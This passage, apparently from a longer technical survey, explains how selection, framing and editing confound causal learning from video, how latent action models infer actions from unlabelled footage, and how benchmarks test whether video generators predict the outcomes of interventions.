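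Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) point out in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that randomised experiments can't remove selection bias. A gardener might toss a coin to decide which of her dying plants get a useless yellow liquid. If she posts every clip of a treated plant, but posts clips of untreated plants only when they revive, the liquid will appear to do harm. The coin toss randomises only the treatment, and she chooses which clips to post after seeing the results.

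Selection by outcome alone, as when people delete their failed attempts, makes actions look more reliable than they are.

### Causes outside the picture

Framing can leave a cause out of the picture, like the approaching train that lowered the level-crossing barrier. If a family's videos often show its dog standing up just before the front door opens, a visitor walking up the path may have caused both events. A wider shot would show the visitor, but the family framed the videos around the dog.

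Framing can also make an object's position in the picture misleading. People tend to centre whatever interests them when they film, which researchers call *photographer bias*. A camera operator who expects a juggler to drop a ball may centre the picture on that ball. The ball's central position would then predict the drop without contributing to it.

The best-known evidence of this habit, called photographer bias, comes from research on where people look. In *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009) recorded the eye movements of 17 people watching 40 video clips. They examined five explanations for why viewers look mostly at the centre of a screen, including photographer bias. Viewers favour the centre even when the most noticeable features are elsewhere, so framing can't be the whole explanation. This research is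 about human attention and doesn't show that a video model mistakes a central position for a cause.

### What a cut leaves out

A cook lights the gas, puts a pan of water on the hob and waits eight minutes for it to boil. In the edited video, she puts the pan down and the water is boiling in the next shot. If the editor also cut the shot of her lighting the gas, a model could learn that putting a pan of water on a hob makes it boil at once, because the flame that heated it is missing from the video.

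Cuts can also join unrelated events. For example, a woman looks up from her book, and the next shot shows a plane, which the crew may have filmed on a different continent. Film-makers call this an *eyeline match*, because the second shot shows what the character is supposed to be looking at. In the causal graph, the script is a common cause of both shots, and her glance has no effect on the plane.

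In a *J-cut*, the sound of the next scene starts before its picture, so a siren may be heard over a shot of a quiet kitchen a second before a street appears. A model that learns from sound and pictures together could mistake the siren for a sound from the kitchen.

How often this matters depends on the pace of the editing. The clips in the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, made in the style of music videos, changed scene abruptly every two to four seconds, so any five-second extract would include at least one change. A security camera may run for days without a cut.

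### Do video models pick up these habits?

Recent video generators can produce camera movement without being told to. In *DreamTour*, Sastry, Karumuri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 24 still images to animate. Without camera instructions, the picture drifted by an average of 30.5 pixels in SANA-Video 2.0 and 12.6 in CogVideoX 1.5.

The researchers then mirrored each image, which is an intervention on the scene. If the layout of the scene determined the drift, the drift should have reversed. In SANA-Video it reversed in only 4% of cases, which suggests a fixed preference for one direction. In CogVideoX it reversed in 46% of cases, so the scene seems to have mattered more there. Three of the five models also moved the camera away from the side with nearer objects in 67–71% of cases. In two models, the amount of zoom correlated with how open the centre of the picture was.

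A model that learned from human camera operators might well behave like this, because they choose movements to suit the scene. But the study did not trace the habits to the training footage, and 24 images is a small sample.

Hou and Rupprecht (2026), in *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models*, found that video generators responded more strongly to horizontal camera movements than to vertical ones. They imposed the movements on five generators by shifting the models' internal representation of each frame instead of describing the movements in words. Horizontal movements increased the amount of motion in the videos by 111%, compared with 42% for vertical ones, and reduced quality slightly less. Hou and Rupprecht note that cameras in real videos also move horizontally more often.

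When asked for very strong camera movements, the models often jumped to a different view or scene instead of moving the camera smoothly, possibly because large changes of viewpoint in the training videos usually came from cuts. Both studies measured camera movement and picture quality, so they don't show whether asking for a zoom makes an event such as a shot at goal more likely.

Video generators also reproduce cuts but control them poorly. *Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 295 detailed plans for multi-shot short films. The models often produced the wrong number of shots and turned gradual transitions into abrupt cuts. MiniMax H3, for example, scored 0.73 out of 1 for causal coherence between shots, but 0.46 for producing the requested visual transition and 0.39 for relations between sound and picture, such as J-cuts. These results show that a user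 can't reliably remove or change the editing while leaving the events alone, though they don't prove that cuts have taught the models false causal patterns.

Some developers want their models to learn editing conventions more thoroughly. In *Cut2Next*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate the next shot of a film using patterns such as the cutaway, which briefly leaves the main action to show something else. *PersonaShot* (2026) tests whether generated videos maintain eyeline matches and follow the 180-degree rule, under which the camera stays on one side of an imaginary line between two characters. A director would want a model to learn these conventions, but a robot that used the same model to predict its surroundings would need to distinguish patterns created by film-making from those that exist in the world.

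Labels could help reduce this confounding. *ShotDirector* (2025) describes a model trained on captions that specify the editing pattern and camera settings of each shot. This turns some of the editor's hidden choices into recorded variables. But the captions don't record why the editor made those choices, so they may not be enough to remove the confounding.

### Changing how the camera records

A fixed camera that runs continuously solves two of these problems, because nobody can zoom in on an event before it happens or choose which minutes to keep. It can still miss causes outside the frame, so several cameras are better than one. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, from three fixed positions. They filmed each event twice to measure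 how much the result varied by chance.

The researchers made these videos to test models, and they chose which events to film and when the models had to start predicting. The whole collection lasts only 53 minutes. Training would require far more footage of this kind, and a continuous recording of an ordinary room might show very little happening.

Cameras worn on the head or chest capture much of what the wearer sees, so they should reduce the gap between the demonstrator's information and the watcher's. But the wearer also controls where the camera points. If she turns towards a kettle before lifting it, her intention to lift it causes both movements, so the turn predicts the lift without causing it, just as the zoom predicts the shot. A robot that turns its own camera towards a kettle therefore should not conclude that somebody is about to lift it.

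Another approach is to give the model a record of the camera's movement as an input. This can help it tell a moving camera from a moving scene, but it doesn't remove the confounding. The football model would still expect a shot after half of the zooms it chose itself, just as the model that opened a box became certain of finding a prize. To avoid this, the training data must also either show what the operator was responding to, both with and without zooms, or include random camera movements. An inexpensive way to get random zooms is to film with a wide, fixed lens and crop the picture at random afterwards.

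Recording camera movement is harder for existing videos because software has to estimate it. According to *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (2026), models that describe videos confuse a zoom, which only magnifies the picture, with moving the camera closer. They also confuse moving objects with a moving camera. Models that try to infer unrecorded actions from video can make the same mistake.

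Even accurate camera instructions may have imprecise results. Two of the five models that Sastry and colleagues tested take a camera path as an input, and both followed every request to move left or right. But in SANA-WM, the camera travelled 2.2 times as far along one path as along its mirror image. The researchers' own method guides generation with rough previews of the requested views. It reduced the average error in direction from 94 to 32 degrees in Wan 2.2, which takes camera instructions as text.

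Software can also find cuts and split a video into separate shots, so that a model never has to predict across a cut. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 individual shots from 3,500 videos for their compression experiment. Splitting removes the false link between the woman's glance and the plane, but it doesn't restore the missing flame, since the clip of boiling water would start with the water already boiling. Splitting also doesn't undo the editor's selection of shots.

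Wei and colleagues started with about 1.7 million Flickr videos, but only about 147,000 (roughly 9%) remained after they removed black borders and steadied the picture. Discarding videos this way is a form of selection, since some kinds of event may be harder to film steadily than others. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses selected UCF101 videos to train newer models to recognise reversed clips. Any training of this kind could teach a model to rely on borders and camera movement unless somebody removes them first.

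### Correcting for the missing clips

Statistical methods can sometimes correct for discarded footage that nobody can retrieve. Bareinboim and colleagues prove exactly when selected records alone are enough to recover the probability of an outcome given an action. Among clips of the same action, the outcome must be unrelated to whether a clip was kept. A channel that posts every video of one trick and a tenth of its videos of another meets this condition, as long as success doesn't influence what it posts.

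If viewers don't know how clips were selected, different situations can look the same to them. Suppose a juggling trick works half the time, and the juggler posts 90% of her successes and 10% of her failures. The trick will work in 90% of the posted clips. Viewers couldn't distinguish this from a trick that works 90% of the time and is posted regardless of the outcome, no matter how many clips they watched.

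Selective posting may preserve a comparison between two actions even when it distorts their success rates. Suppose the first juggler has another trick that works 20% of the time, and she applies the same posting rule to both. The harder trick succeeds in 69% of its posted clips. The real odds of success are 1 to 1 for the easier trick and 1 to 4 for the harder one, a difference of a factor of four. In the posted clips, the odds are 9 to 1 and 9 to 4, which differ by the same factor. But this *odds ratio* becomes misleading if she posts a larger share of her failures at the harder trick than at the easier one, because the effect of failure on whether a clip is posted then depends on the trick.

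Outside data can solve some cases that the clips alone cannot. Bareinboim and colleagues extend back-door adjustment to selected records:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, selected) × P(z)

Here z is whatever we adjust for, x is the action and y is the outcome. Suppose that in online clips, a high flame burns the food 5% of the time in professional kitchens and 30% of the time in home kitchens. Professional kitchens account for 80% of the clips with a high flame, so food burns in 10% of those clips. If a survey shows that only 20% of all cooking happens in professional kitchens, the corrected figure is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

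This correction has three demanding requirements. First, adjusting for the type of kitchen must remove any confounding between the flame and the burning. Second, among clips with the same flame and type of kitchen, those showing burnt food must be as likely to appear online as those that don't. A platform that promotes kitchen disasters would violate this requirement. Third, analysts must measure the mix of kitchens in a source without the same selection. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) sets out further assumptions under which analysts can deal with selection and confounding together.

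*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) relies more on assumptions about the mathematical shape of the data. Suppose a channel posts only jumps higher than two metres. If we know that the heights of all jumps follow a bell curve, we can use the shape of the visible part to work out the rest of the curve, including its average. The paper proves that similar reasoning can recover average effects for a broad family of smooth curves, even if analysts don't know exactly how the selection worked.

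They assume that the records include every confounder and that positivity held before the selection. They also assume that outcomes vary continuously, like the height of a jump. An outcome with only two possible values, such as whether a glass broke or a door opened, has no curve to extend.

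## Can a model tell from unlabelled video which changes were caused by actions?

Internet video rarely comes with *action labels*, which record what somebody did at each frame. Someone has to collect these labels while the action happens, often by steering a robot by remote control. *Latent action models* are meant to learn without them. They infer a code from two successive frames, and their designers hope that this *latent action* stands for what the person or robot did between them.

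### Two networks and a bottleneck

Training repeats three steps on many pairs of frames:

1. An *inverse model* takes an earlier frame and a later one, and outputs a code.
2. A *forward model* takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame.
3. The training program adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to the real later frame.

In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025), Zhang, Pearce and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

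loss = average of ‖o′ − F(o, z)‖², where z = I(o, o′)

Here o is the earlier frame, o′ is the later frame, z is the code, I is the inverse model and F is the forward model. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real later frames.

The inverse model receives the frame that the forward model has to predict. As Lachapelle (2025) points out in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, the inverse model could copy that frame into the code and the forward model could copy it out again, which would make the predictions perfect but the codes useless. A *bottleneck* prevents this by limiting what the code can hold, for example to a few numbers or to one of a few values.

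Suppose a video shows a square that moves one step left, right, up or down between frames. A code with only four possible values can't describe the whole later frame, but it can specify which way the square moved. That is all the forward model needs, because it already has the earlier frame. However, the loss doesn't require a value to have the same meaning everywhere, so the value that means "left" in one part of the picture could mean "up" in another.

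Once trained, the inverse model can label any amount of video with codes. Developers then train a policy to predict the code from the current frame, which is behavioural cloning with codes in place of actions. They use a small set of labelled recordings to translate the codes into real movements. They can also keep the forward model as a world model. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) starts from a pretrained video generator, which already predicts later frames, and uses it as both the inverse and the forward model.

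### A television that changes channel

The basic obstacle is that a video can look the same whether or not an action caused the changes in it. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a film of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be broken, or somebody out of shot may have a remote control.

Even if we knew somebody had a remote control, we couldn't tell how well it worked. As with the lift button, occasional presses of a reliable button can look the same as constant presses of an unreliable one.

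A latent action model would learn a code for "the channel changed" in all these cases, because the code improves its predictions no matter what caused the change.

### Viewers with different habits

Schur's solution is to record who was watching. If the channel changes much more often for some viewers than for others on the same set, the viewers must be doing something. For each frame, the video shows how often each possible next frame follows for each demonstrator, and

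P(next frame | frame, demonstrator) = Σ P(next frame | frame, action) × P(action | frame, demonstrator)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The demonstrator's identity works much like an instrumental variable, except that nobody has recorded the treatment.

Schur proves that the video determines both the effects of the actions and each demonstrator's habits, under these main assumptions:

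- the current frame contains everything from the past that still matters;
- the demonstrator's identity affects the next frame only through the action (*exclusion*);
- the demonstrators' habits differ enough in every situation (*diversity*);
- the number of actions is known, and no action's effect is a mixture of the others' effects.

The result holds only up to relabelling. A model might learn from the video that there are two actions and what each does, but not which one is called "press". A few labelled examples are enough to match the names to the actions if effects change smoothly from one situation to the next.

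Many combinations of effects and habits may fit the same video. The proof picks the one in which the actions' effects differ as little as possible, and shows that this is the true one if the demonstrators are diverse enough. The case of two actions shows how much diversity that takes. Suppose the channel changes in 80% of minutes when Anna watches and 20% when Ben watches the same set. All of these explanations fit:

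| Channel changes after a press | Channel changes without a press | Anna presses | Ben presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% of minutes | 20% of minutes |
| 90% | 10% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The proof's rule selects the bottom row, where pressing makes the least difference. That is correct only if Anna presses every minute and Ben never does. If the top row is true, the rule estimates the effect of a press as 60 percentage points instead of 100. In general, with two actions, Schur's diversity condition requires that in every situation someone always takes one action and someone else always takes the other, so adding viewers who sometimes take each action doesn't help.

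Small departures from the diversity condition cause only small errors. If pressing always worked, the set never changed by itself, and Anna pressed in 95% of minutes and Ben in 5%, the rule would estimate an effect of 90 points instead of the true 100. Even without the diversity condition, if the exclusion assumption holds, the gap between Anna and Ben shows that pressing changes the chance of a new channel by at least 60 points.

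With three actions, no demonstrator has to take the same action every time. Six demonstrators would be enough if each took one action 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, and no two demonstrators shared both the same more frequent action and the same less frequent one. But for every action, there must still be some demonstrators who never take it.

Exclusion is hard to satisfy with internet video. If Anna and Ben watch different televisions at home, Anna's may be faulty, and the method would wrongly classify the fault as one of her habits. People who film themselves cooking differ in their knives and stoves as well as in what they do. Recordings of many players on the same level of a video game come closer to satisfying exclusion, but somebody has to record who played. Schur proposes a training method based on the theorem but reports no experiments with it.

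### When one demonstrator is enough

Lachapelle needs only one demonstrator, because he assumes that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame. A television that obeys this rule never changes channel by itself, so every difference in what follows the same frame must come from an action. He proves that training then produces codes that match the actions one to one and keep the same meaning everywhere, if four conditions hold:

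- each action's effect varies smoothly with the situation;
- two different actions never have the same effect in the same situation;
- the situations in which people take a given action form one connected region;
- for any two actions, there are some situations in which people take either.

The codes must also be discrete, with at least as many values as there are actions. This helps explain why designers have had success with discrete codes. A discrete code can't change gradually, so if its meaning differed between two situations, it would have to change abruptly somewhere between them. Lachapelle's training objective rules out such abrupt changes within a connected region.

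The theorem does not hold for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. If a driver brakes whenever the picture shows a hazard, the forward model can learn to predict a slower car from the hazard alone. The code then adds no information, and the inverse model may always output the same value. Using several drivers who are each consistent but respond differently to the same hazard would avoid this problem, and Schur's theorem requires a similar mix.

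### Codes follow the largest changes

Ordinary video contains many changes that no action explains. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a clip in which a gripper pushes an object while the camera pans and a windmill turns. Only the push is the robot's action, but the forward model has to predict all three movements. A change that the agent of interest did not cause, such as the windmill's turning, is called an *exogenous change*.

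Zhang and colleagues worked out what the code records in a simplified model where both networks are linear and the later frame is the sum of three parts:

o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change due to the action and ε is the exogenous change. If neither depends on the earlier frame, training the model amounts to *principal component analysis* of q + ε. This standard method summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, so the code records the largest variations, whether or not the action caused them.

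For example, suppose the gripper's movement has a variance of 1, the windmill's has a variance of 4, and the code can hold only one number. A code that describes the gripper leaves the windmill's movement unpredicted, so the average squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a code that describes the windmill. Training will therefore produce a code for the windmill.

Simulations confirmed this. The code captured the action first when other agents' effects had a quarter of the variance of the action's effects, but captured the other agents first when their effects had four times the variance. In the second case, no code size excluded the other agents' effects. Faint random noise spread evenly over the frame, like camera sensor noise, made almost no difference.

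Action labels for 1% of the examples were enough to correct the problem in these simulations. Zhang and colleagues added a small network that had to predict the real action from the code, so a code for the windmill no longer gave the lowest loss. They found that codes contained less information about the action when the demonstrator's behaviour was more predictable. They recommend more exploratory recordings, because expert recordings alone may not be enough.

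### Why the background enters the code

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, trace the problem to the loss. To predict a later frame accurately, the forward model needs information about that frame's background. This information is only in the later frame, which the forward model can access only through the code. Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a code that omits the new background cannot achieve the lowest possible loss if the background varies enough.

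LAPA, an existing latent action model, was tested on videos of a robot arm. Each video had a copy in which a different, simulated robot made the same movement. The inverse model received an earlier frame with the original robot and a later frame with the substitute. The forward model then received the resulting code and the same earlier frame. If the code described only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot in its new position. Instead, the robot in the prediction looked like the substitute.

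The researchers measured the similarity between pictures in decibels. The swap made the prediction 7.3 decibels less similar to the original robot's later frame than an ordinary prediction was. Its similarity to the substitute's later frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than when the substitute appeared in both frames.

They then trained the same kind of model from scratch with three remedies. The table shows how badly a simple formula recovered the arm's real movement from the codes (always guessing the average scores about 1) and which robot the prediction resembled more after a swap.

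| Training | Error in the arm's movement | After a swap, the prediction looks more like |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.42 | the substitute |
| Codes must also predict the real actions | 0.12 | the original |
| Codes from one version must also predict the other version | 0.36 | the original |
| Frames first pass through DINOv2, a pretrained image model | 0.32 | the original |

DINOv2 helps because its output depends more on the objects in a picture than on individual pixels, so a change in the background alters it less. In a separate simulation of a running cheetah with shifting colours and camera angles, each remedy at least tripled the score of a policy trained on the codes. One remedy there was to make the codes predict *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves. Software can compute optical flow without action labels.

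All of this assumes that the agent's actions are independent of the exogenous changes. A camera operator who zooms in because a shot is coming breaks this assumption, since the zoom then carries information about the action. Training codes from one version to predict another also requires two recordings of the same movement, for example from different cameras, and most internet videos have only one.

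Other designs try to keep the background out from the start. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, compress each frame into a description of the agent before computing the code. They report recovering actions better on control tasks with visual distractions and on six sets of real robot videos. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) replaces the single code with several, each affecting a limited part of the picture.

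Labels seem to matter less when actions produce most of the movement on screen. *DreamX* (2026) derives codes from a video generator and trains on recordings of people and robots handling objects. Adding action labels made little difference to its performance, and moving hands and grippers influenced its codes more than other parts of the picture did. This fits the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which the code captures the action first if the action causes the largest changes.

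### Which maze is mine?

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exogenous change can make video exponentially worse than action-labelled data. They imagine videos of a grid of identical mazes, each with an agent moving through it. A learner that studies these videos will later control one of the agents, but the videos don't show which one.

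Suppose the picture contains nine mazes, each with an agent that can be in ten positions. With information about which maze matters, a learner needs only ten values to describe the situation, but without it the learner has to track all nine mazes, which takes 10⁹ (a billion) values. Action labels would solve the problem, because the label "left" would match leftward movement in only one maze.

The theorem applies when one program learns to turn each video frame into one of a limited number of values, and a second program then learns to act while seeing only those values. The researchers keep the representation fixed while the second program learns. Misra and colleagues prove that if there are too few values, there is some environment where the second program's score falls short of the best possible by more than a chosen margin. This is true for any amount of video and practice, even if the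 videos show every situation. For a margin of 0.01, the representation needs more than 2²⁴ values, or about 17 million, and halving the margin roughly squares that number.

This result depends on freezing the representation, because a learner that could revise it while acting would need only to press "left" and watch which agent moved. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Misra and colleagues say it applies to latent action models in general, but they expect such models to do well in 3D games, where the player's action usually accounts for most of what changes on screen. They also prove that when there is no exogenous change, a model trained to predict future frames can learn a good representation from video alone.

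Their experiments tested such representations, but not latent action codes. They used a simple grid world and two versions of a shooting game, with ten coloured diamonds drawn over the picture. In the grid world, a model trained to predict future frames still worked well when the diamonds jumped about at random. When the diamonds moved along steady paths, learning from the model's representation became much harder, and larger or more numerous diamonds made it harder still.

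Another method, trained to judge whether one frame follows another, failed completely when the steadily moving diamonds were present. It could probably solve its training task by tracking the diamonds and ignoring the player. ACRO, a method that used action labels, did best on every task. It learns to predict the action from two frames, and the diamonds don't help with that.

### Latent actions from YouTube

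Most latent action models have trained on games or on videos of robots at work, where one agent causes most of the changes. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained theirs on a huge, uncurated collection of YouTube videos, in which people dance, cars drive into view and the camera moves. Their model predicts the output of a pretrained video network, V-JEPA 2, instead of pixels, which should make it less sensitive to unimportant details. They compared three bottlenecks:

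- *sparse* codes contain 128 numbers, and training pushes most of them towards zero;
- *noisy* codes also contain 128 numbers, but training adds random noise that blurs fine detail;
- *discrete* codes must come from a fixed list of up to 32,768 entries.

Sparse and noisy codes could carry anything from almost nothing to a detailed description, depending on how strongly training restricted them. Models with discrete codes behaved much like a model without codes, even when the list of possible codes was long. In a clip of a man walking into a room, the sparse and noisy codes produced a recognisable man, while the discrete codes produced something more like a blob. Lachapelle's argument for discrete codes depends on a fixed set of separate actions, which YouTube videos don't contain.

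To check whether the codes copied the next frame, the researchers joined unrelated videos. A model that copied would predict the frame after the cut as well as any other, but the prediction error there at least doubled for all three kinds of code. Less restricted codes revealed more of the new scene, although the picture was very poor. This is compatible with the swap test by Lee and colleagues, since a code can contain part of the next frame, such as a robot's appearance, without containing all of it.

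The codes also worked outside the videos they came from. The researchers took codes from a video of a man moving left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. The ball stopped and moved left. When they inferred new codes from the altered video and applied them to the original, the man moved left again. Across many random pairs of videos, using codes inferred this way raised the prediction error by 3% to 34%. The error rose more for less restricted codes, but they still gave better predictions than tightly restricted ones.

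In a further test, Garrido and colleagues applied codes from a video of a walking man to a film of two people, and only the person nearest to the man's position in the picture began to move. The code seems to mean "whatever is here moves left", where "here" is a position relative to the camera. They attribute this to the variety of bodies and objects in the videos, which have little in common except being filmed by a camera.

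These tests show that the codes capture movements that can occur in other scenes, but not whether somebody caused those movements on purpose. A branch swinging left in the wind could produce much the same code as a person stepping left.

### From codes to a robot's movements

To use the model for planning, Garrido and colleagues trained a small network, the *controller*, to translate real actions into codes, using labelled recordings from a robot arm and from a wheeled robot. The controller needed the scene as input as well as the action, because the same arm movement requires a different code when the camera is in a different place. When given only the action, it learned to output a code for no movement.

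A planner then tested hundreds of possible movements. For each one, the controller produced a code, the forward model predicted the result, and the planner compared the prediction with a picture of the goal. The researchers scored the plans against the movements in real recordings, without running them on a robot. The table shows the errors for the least restricted version of each code, in metres for the arm and as a standard measure of path error for the wheeled robot.

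| Model | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy codes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sparse codes | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Discrete codes | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Best comparison model trained with action labels | 0.05 | 0.35 |

V-JEPA 2-AC, a similar model that learned from labelled robot actions, had an error of 0.15 on the arm. So passive training on YouTube, plus a little labelled data for the controller, matched one model trained with labels throughout, but not the best such model. Discrete codes did nearly as well as the others here because the movements were simple. Training the latent action model on unlabelled videos of the robot arm reduced the error to 0.06. Using more YouTube videos improved predictions of natural scenes but had no clear effect on planning.

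Because the inverse model sees the later frame, its code may also record chance outcomes that nobody controls. In a film of somebody rolling a die, the code may record that the die landed on six, and the forward model will then predict the six perfectly. But nobody can choose to roll a six, so a controller that knows only how the person's hand moved can't supply that part of the code. In the robot-arm recordings, the prediction error for the least restricted sparse codes rose from 0.09 when the codes came from the inverse model to 0.14 when they came from the controller. For more tightly restricted noisy codes, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.11.

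Garrido and colleagues described planning directly in codes, without a controller, as an open problem. *CLAW* (2026) does this with a model trained only on unlabelled video, by searching for a sequence of codes whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. A robot would still need labelled data or practice to turn those codes into movements. It would also need to know which codes represent changes it can cause, because the best plan for getting a cup onto a table might include the code for another person bringing one in.

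## How well do video models predict the result of an intervention?

A video model may produce a convincing clip of a car braking hard just by reproducing how cars usually slow down, so one clip is weak evidence that it can predict the effect of braking. A better test is to generate a second clip from the same starting frame in which the car brakes gently and should roll further before it stops. If the car stops at the same point in both clips, the model has failed to predict the effect of braking harder, however realistic each clip looks. This matters for robots, which would choose between actions by comparing their predicted results.

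### Two clips that should differ

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) built 319 tests of this kind for *What-If World*. Each starts from a frame of real driving or robot-arm footage, taken just before an action begins. Two prompts describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, such as how hard the car brakes or whether the road is icy. Neither prompt gives the result. If the frame contradicted a prompt, for example by showing a dry road when the prompt described an icy one, the researchers edited that detail in the frame.

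An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two clips on four criteria:

- *action*: the clips show visibly different actions, as the prompts require;
- *physics*: the clips match until the action, then diverge in a physically plausible way;
- *scene*: the background and camera are the same in both;
- *outcome*: the final states differ in the direction that physics predicts.

The paired score is the average pass rate on these four criteria. The judge also checked each clip by itself on the first three.

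| Model | Clips judged singly | Paired score | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
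| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No model exceeded 52% on the paired score, and the four open models averaged 28%. Even these figures overstate how well the models predict effects, because a model that ignored the change and returned the same steady clip twice would score 25% by passing on scene and failing the other three criteria. The outcome column is a better measure of whether a model predicts effects, and the nine models averaged 25% on it.

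Their success depended heavily on what the researchers changed:

| What differed between the prompts | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| How hard or how far the action went | 40.4% |
| Where the action took place | 30.9% |
| The material or the weather | 23.9% |
| Obstacles, or an object's mass | 15.5% |
| The timing or order of actions | 15.3% |
| Friction | 14.2% |

Friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force, but Cai and colleagues suggest that the models do better when a change is easy to see. A car that accelerates hard looks different from one that creeps forward, whereas a light cup and a heavy block can look the same in the first frame. In one pair, a model covered the road in snow, but the car stopped in about the same distance as on a dry road. In another, a robot's gripper closed in mid-air before it reached a marker pen, and the pen still rose with it. Robot footage seldom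 shows a gripper closing too early, so a model could easily learn that a gripper near an object picks it up.

The researchers stress that judging clips one at a time can hide such failures. This is mainly a problem when judges look only at realism. In 314 pairs, both clips passed every individual check, including whether they showed the requested action, and only 8% of these pairs had the wrong outcome. Most failures therefore left some sign in a single clip, such as a car that never braked.

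### Is a prompt an intervention?

These tests describe interventions in words, which is not quite the same as do(X = x). A model trained on captioned video learns which clips go with which captions, so its response to "the car brakes hard" predicts what videos with that description show, which is an association. The careful driver brakes hard only when there is a hazard, so a model trained on her footage might add a lorry to the scene. Fixing the first frame rules out some such additions, but a lorry could still drive into shot later.

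In about half of the pairs with a wrong outcome, the judge noted that the requested action or its effect never started. These failures may show that the model follows instructions poorly rather than that it mispredicts the action's effect. Only about 10% of the wrong outcomes went in the opposite direction from the correct one, as when a car that was supposed to brake got closer to the taxi in front.

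The judge, Gemini, is another source of error. It agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions, and humans agreed with each other on 84%, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini also received both prompts and leading questions, such as whether the second car stopped in a shorter distance, which could bias its answers toward the expected result.

### Newer models and a stricter judge

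*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) tests video models on 222 pairs of short scientific experiments. In one pair, an orange floats in water because its peel contains air, but a peeled orange sinks. A judge who wasn't told the conditions saw frames from one clip at a time and answered neutral questions, such as whether "the round fruit" sank. A model had to get both clips right to pass.

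The best of ten models, Seedance 2.5, passed on 24.8% of pairs. Kling 3.0 passed on 15.8% and Wan 3.0 on 12.6%, while the six open models ranged from 1.4% to 9.0%. A model that clearly showed one of the two possible results at random in each clip would pass on 25%. The results were not random, however. When both clips showed a clear result, the two results matched in 56% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For example, Seedance 2.5 made both oranges float.

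Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain all of the models' errors in video, because two of the models, Cosmos3-Super and Cosmos3-Nano, can also answer questions in text and did much better that way. Cosmos3-Super correctly described both results for 63% of the pairs but showed both correctly in video for only 9%. For Cosmos3-Nano, the figures were 45% and 5%.

The researchers also added the correct result to the prompts for the six open models. This raised their average from 5.6% to 19.5%, and the best, MiniMax-H3, reached 33.3%. So even when a model no longer had to predict the result, it usually failed to show it. We therefore can't tell from a low score how much of the failure comes from predicting effects and how much from drawing them. The distinction makes little difference for a robot that plans with video, since it would act on the wrong clip either way.

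Models did somewhat better when the difference within a pair was visible in the first frame. Seedance 2.5 passed 31% of these pairs, compared with 19% of pairs where only the text differed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate a scene's initial appearance with a familiar result, and that this association outweighs the condition in the prompt.

### Changing the scene instead of the words

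Researchers can intervene more directly in a simulator by changing a scene and running it again. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, did this with 50 simulated chain reactions, such as rows of dominoes. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass. The opening frame showed every change except the change in mass, so the prompt specified the mass.

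The researchers then measured whether movement appeared or disappeared where it did in the simulation, and whether everything the change didn't affect carried on as before. Nine open models did poorly on both measures across 225 pairs. The highest scores for preserving unaffected movement were only around 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1. Some pairs of clips were almost identical despite an important change, while in others the change disturbed movements it should not have affected.

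Many clips failed too early to test a chain of causes. In an audit of 90 clips, 84% of the first errors were basic failures, in which objects did not stay consistent or an expected event did not occur. Giving the models a description of the whole chain of events in advance helped them show the right events, but improved the timing and position of the movement much less.

This scoring compares each clip with a single simulated result, but a picture doesn't show how slippery a table is or how fast a ball is moving. A clip could therefore score poorly for showing a different result that is just as possible.

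*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) allows for this by simulating three versions of each event and comparing a clip with the closest version. The events are simple ones in which an object rolls off an edge, hits another object or passes behind one. *CRONOS* varies the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings, the kind of object and its colour.

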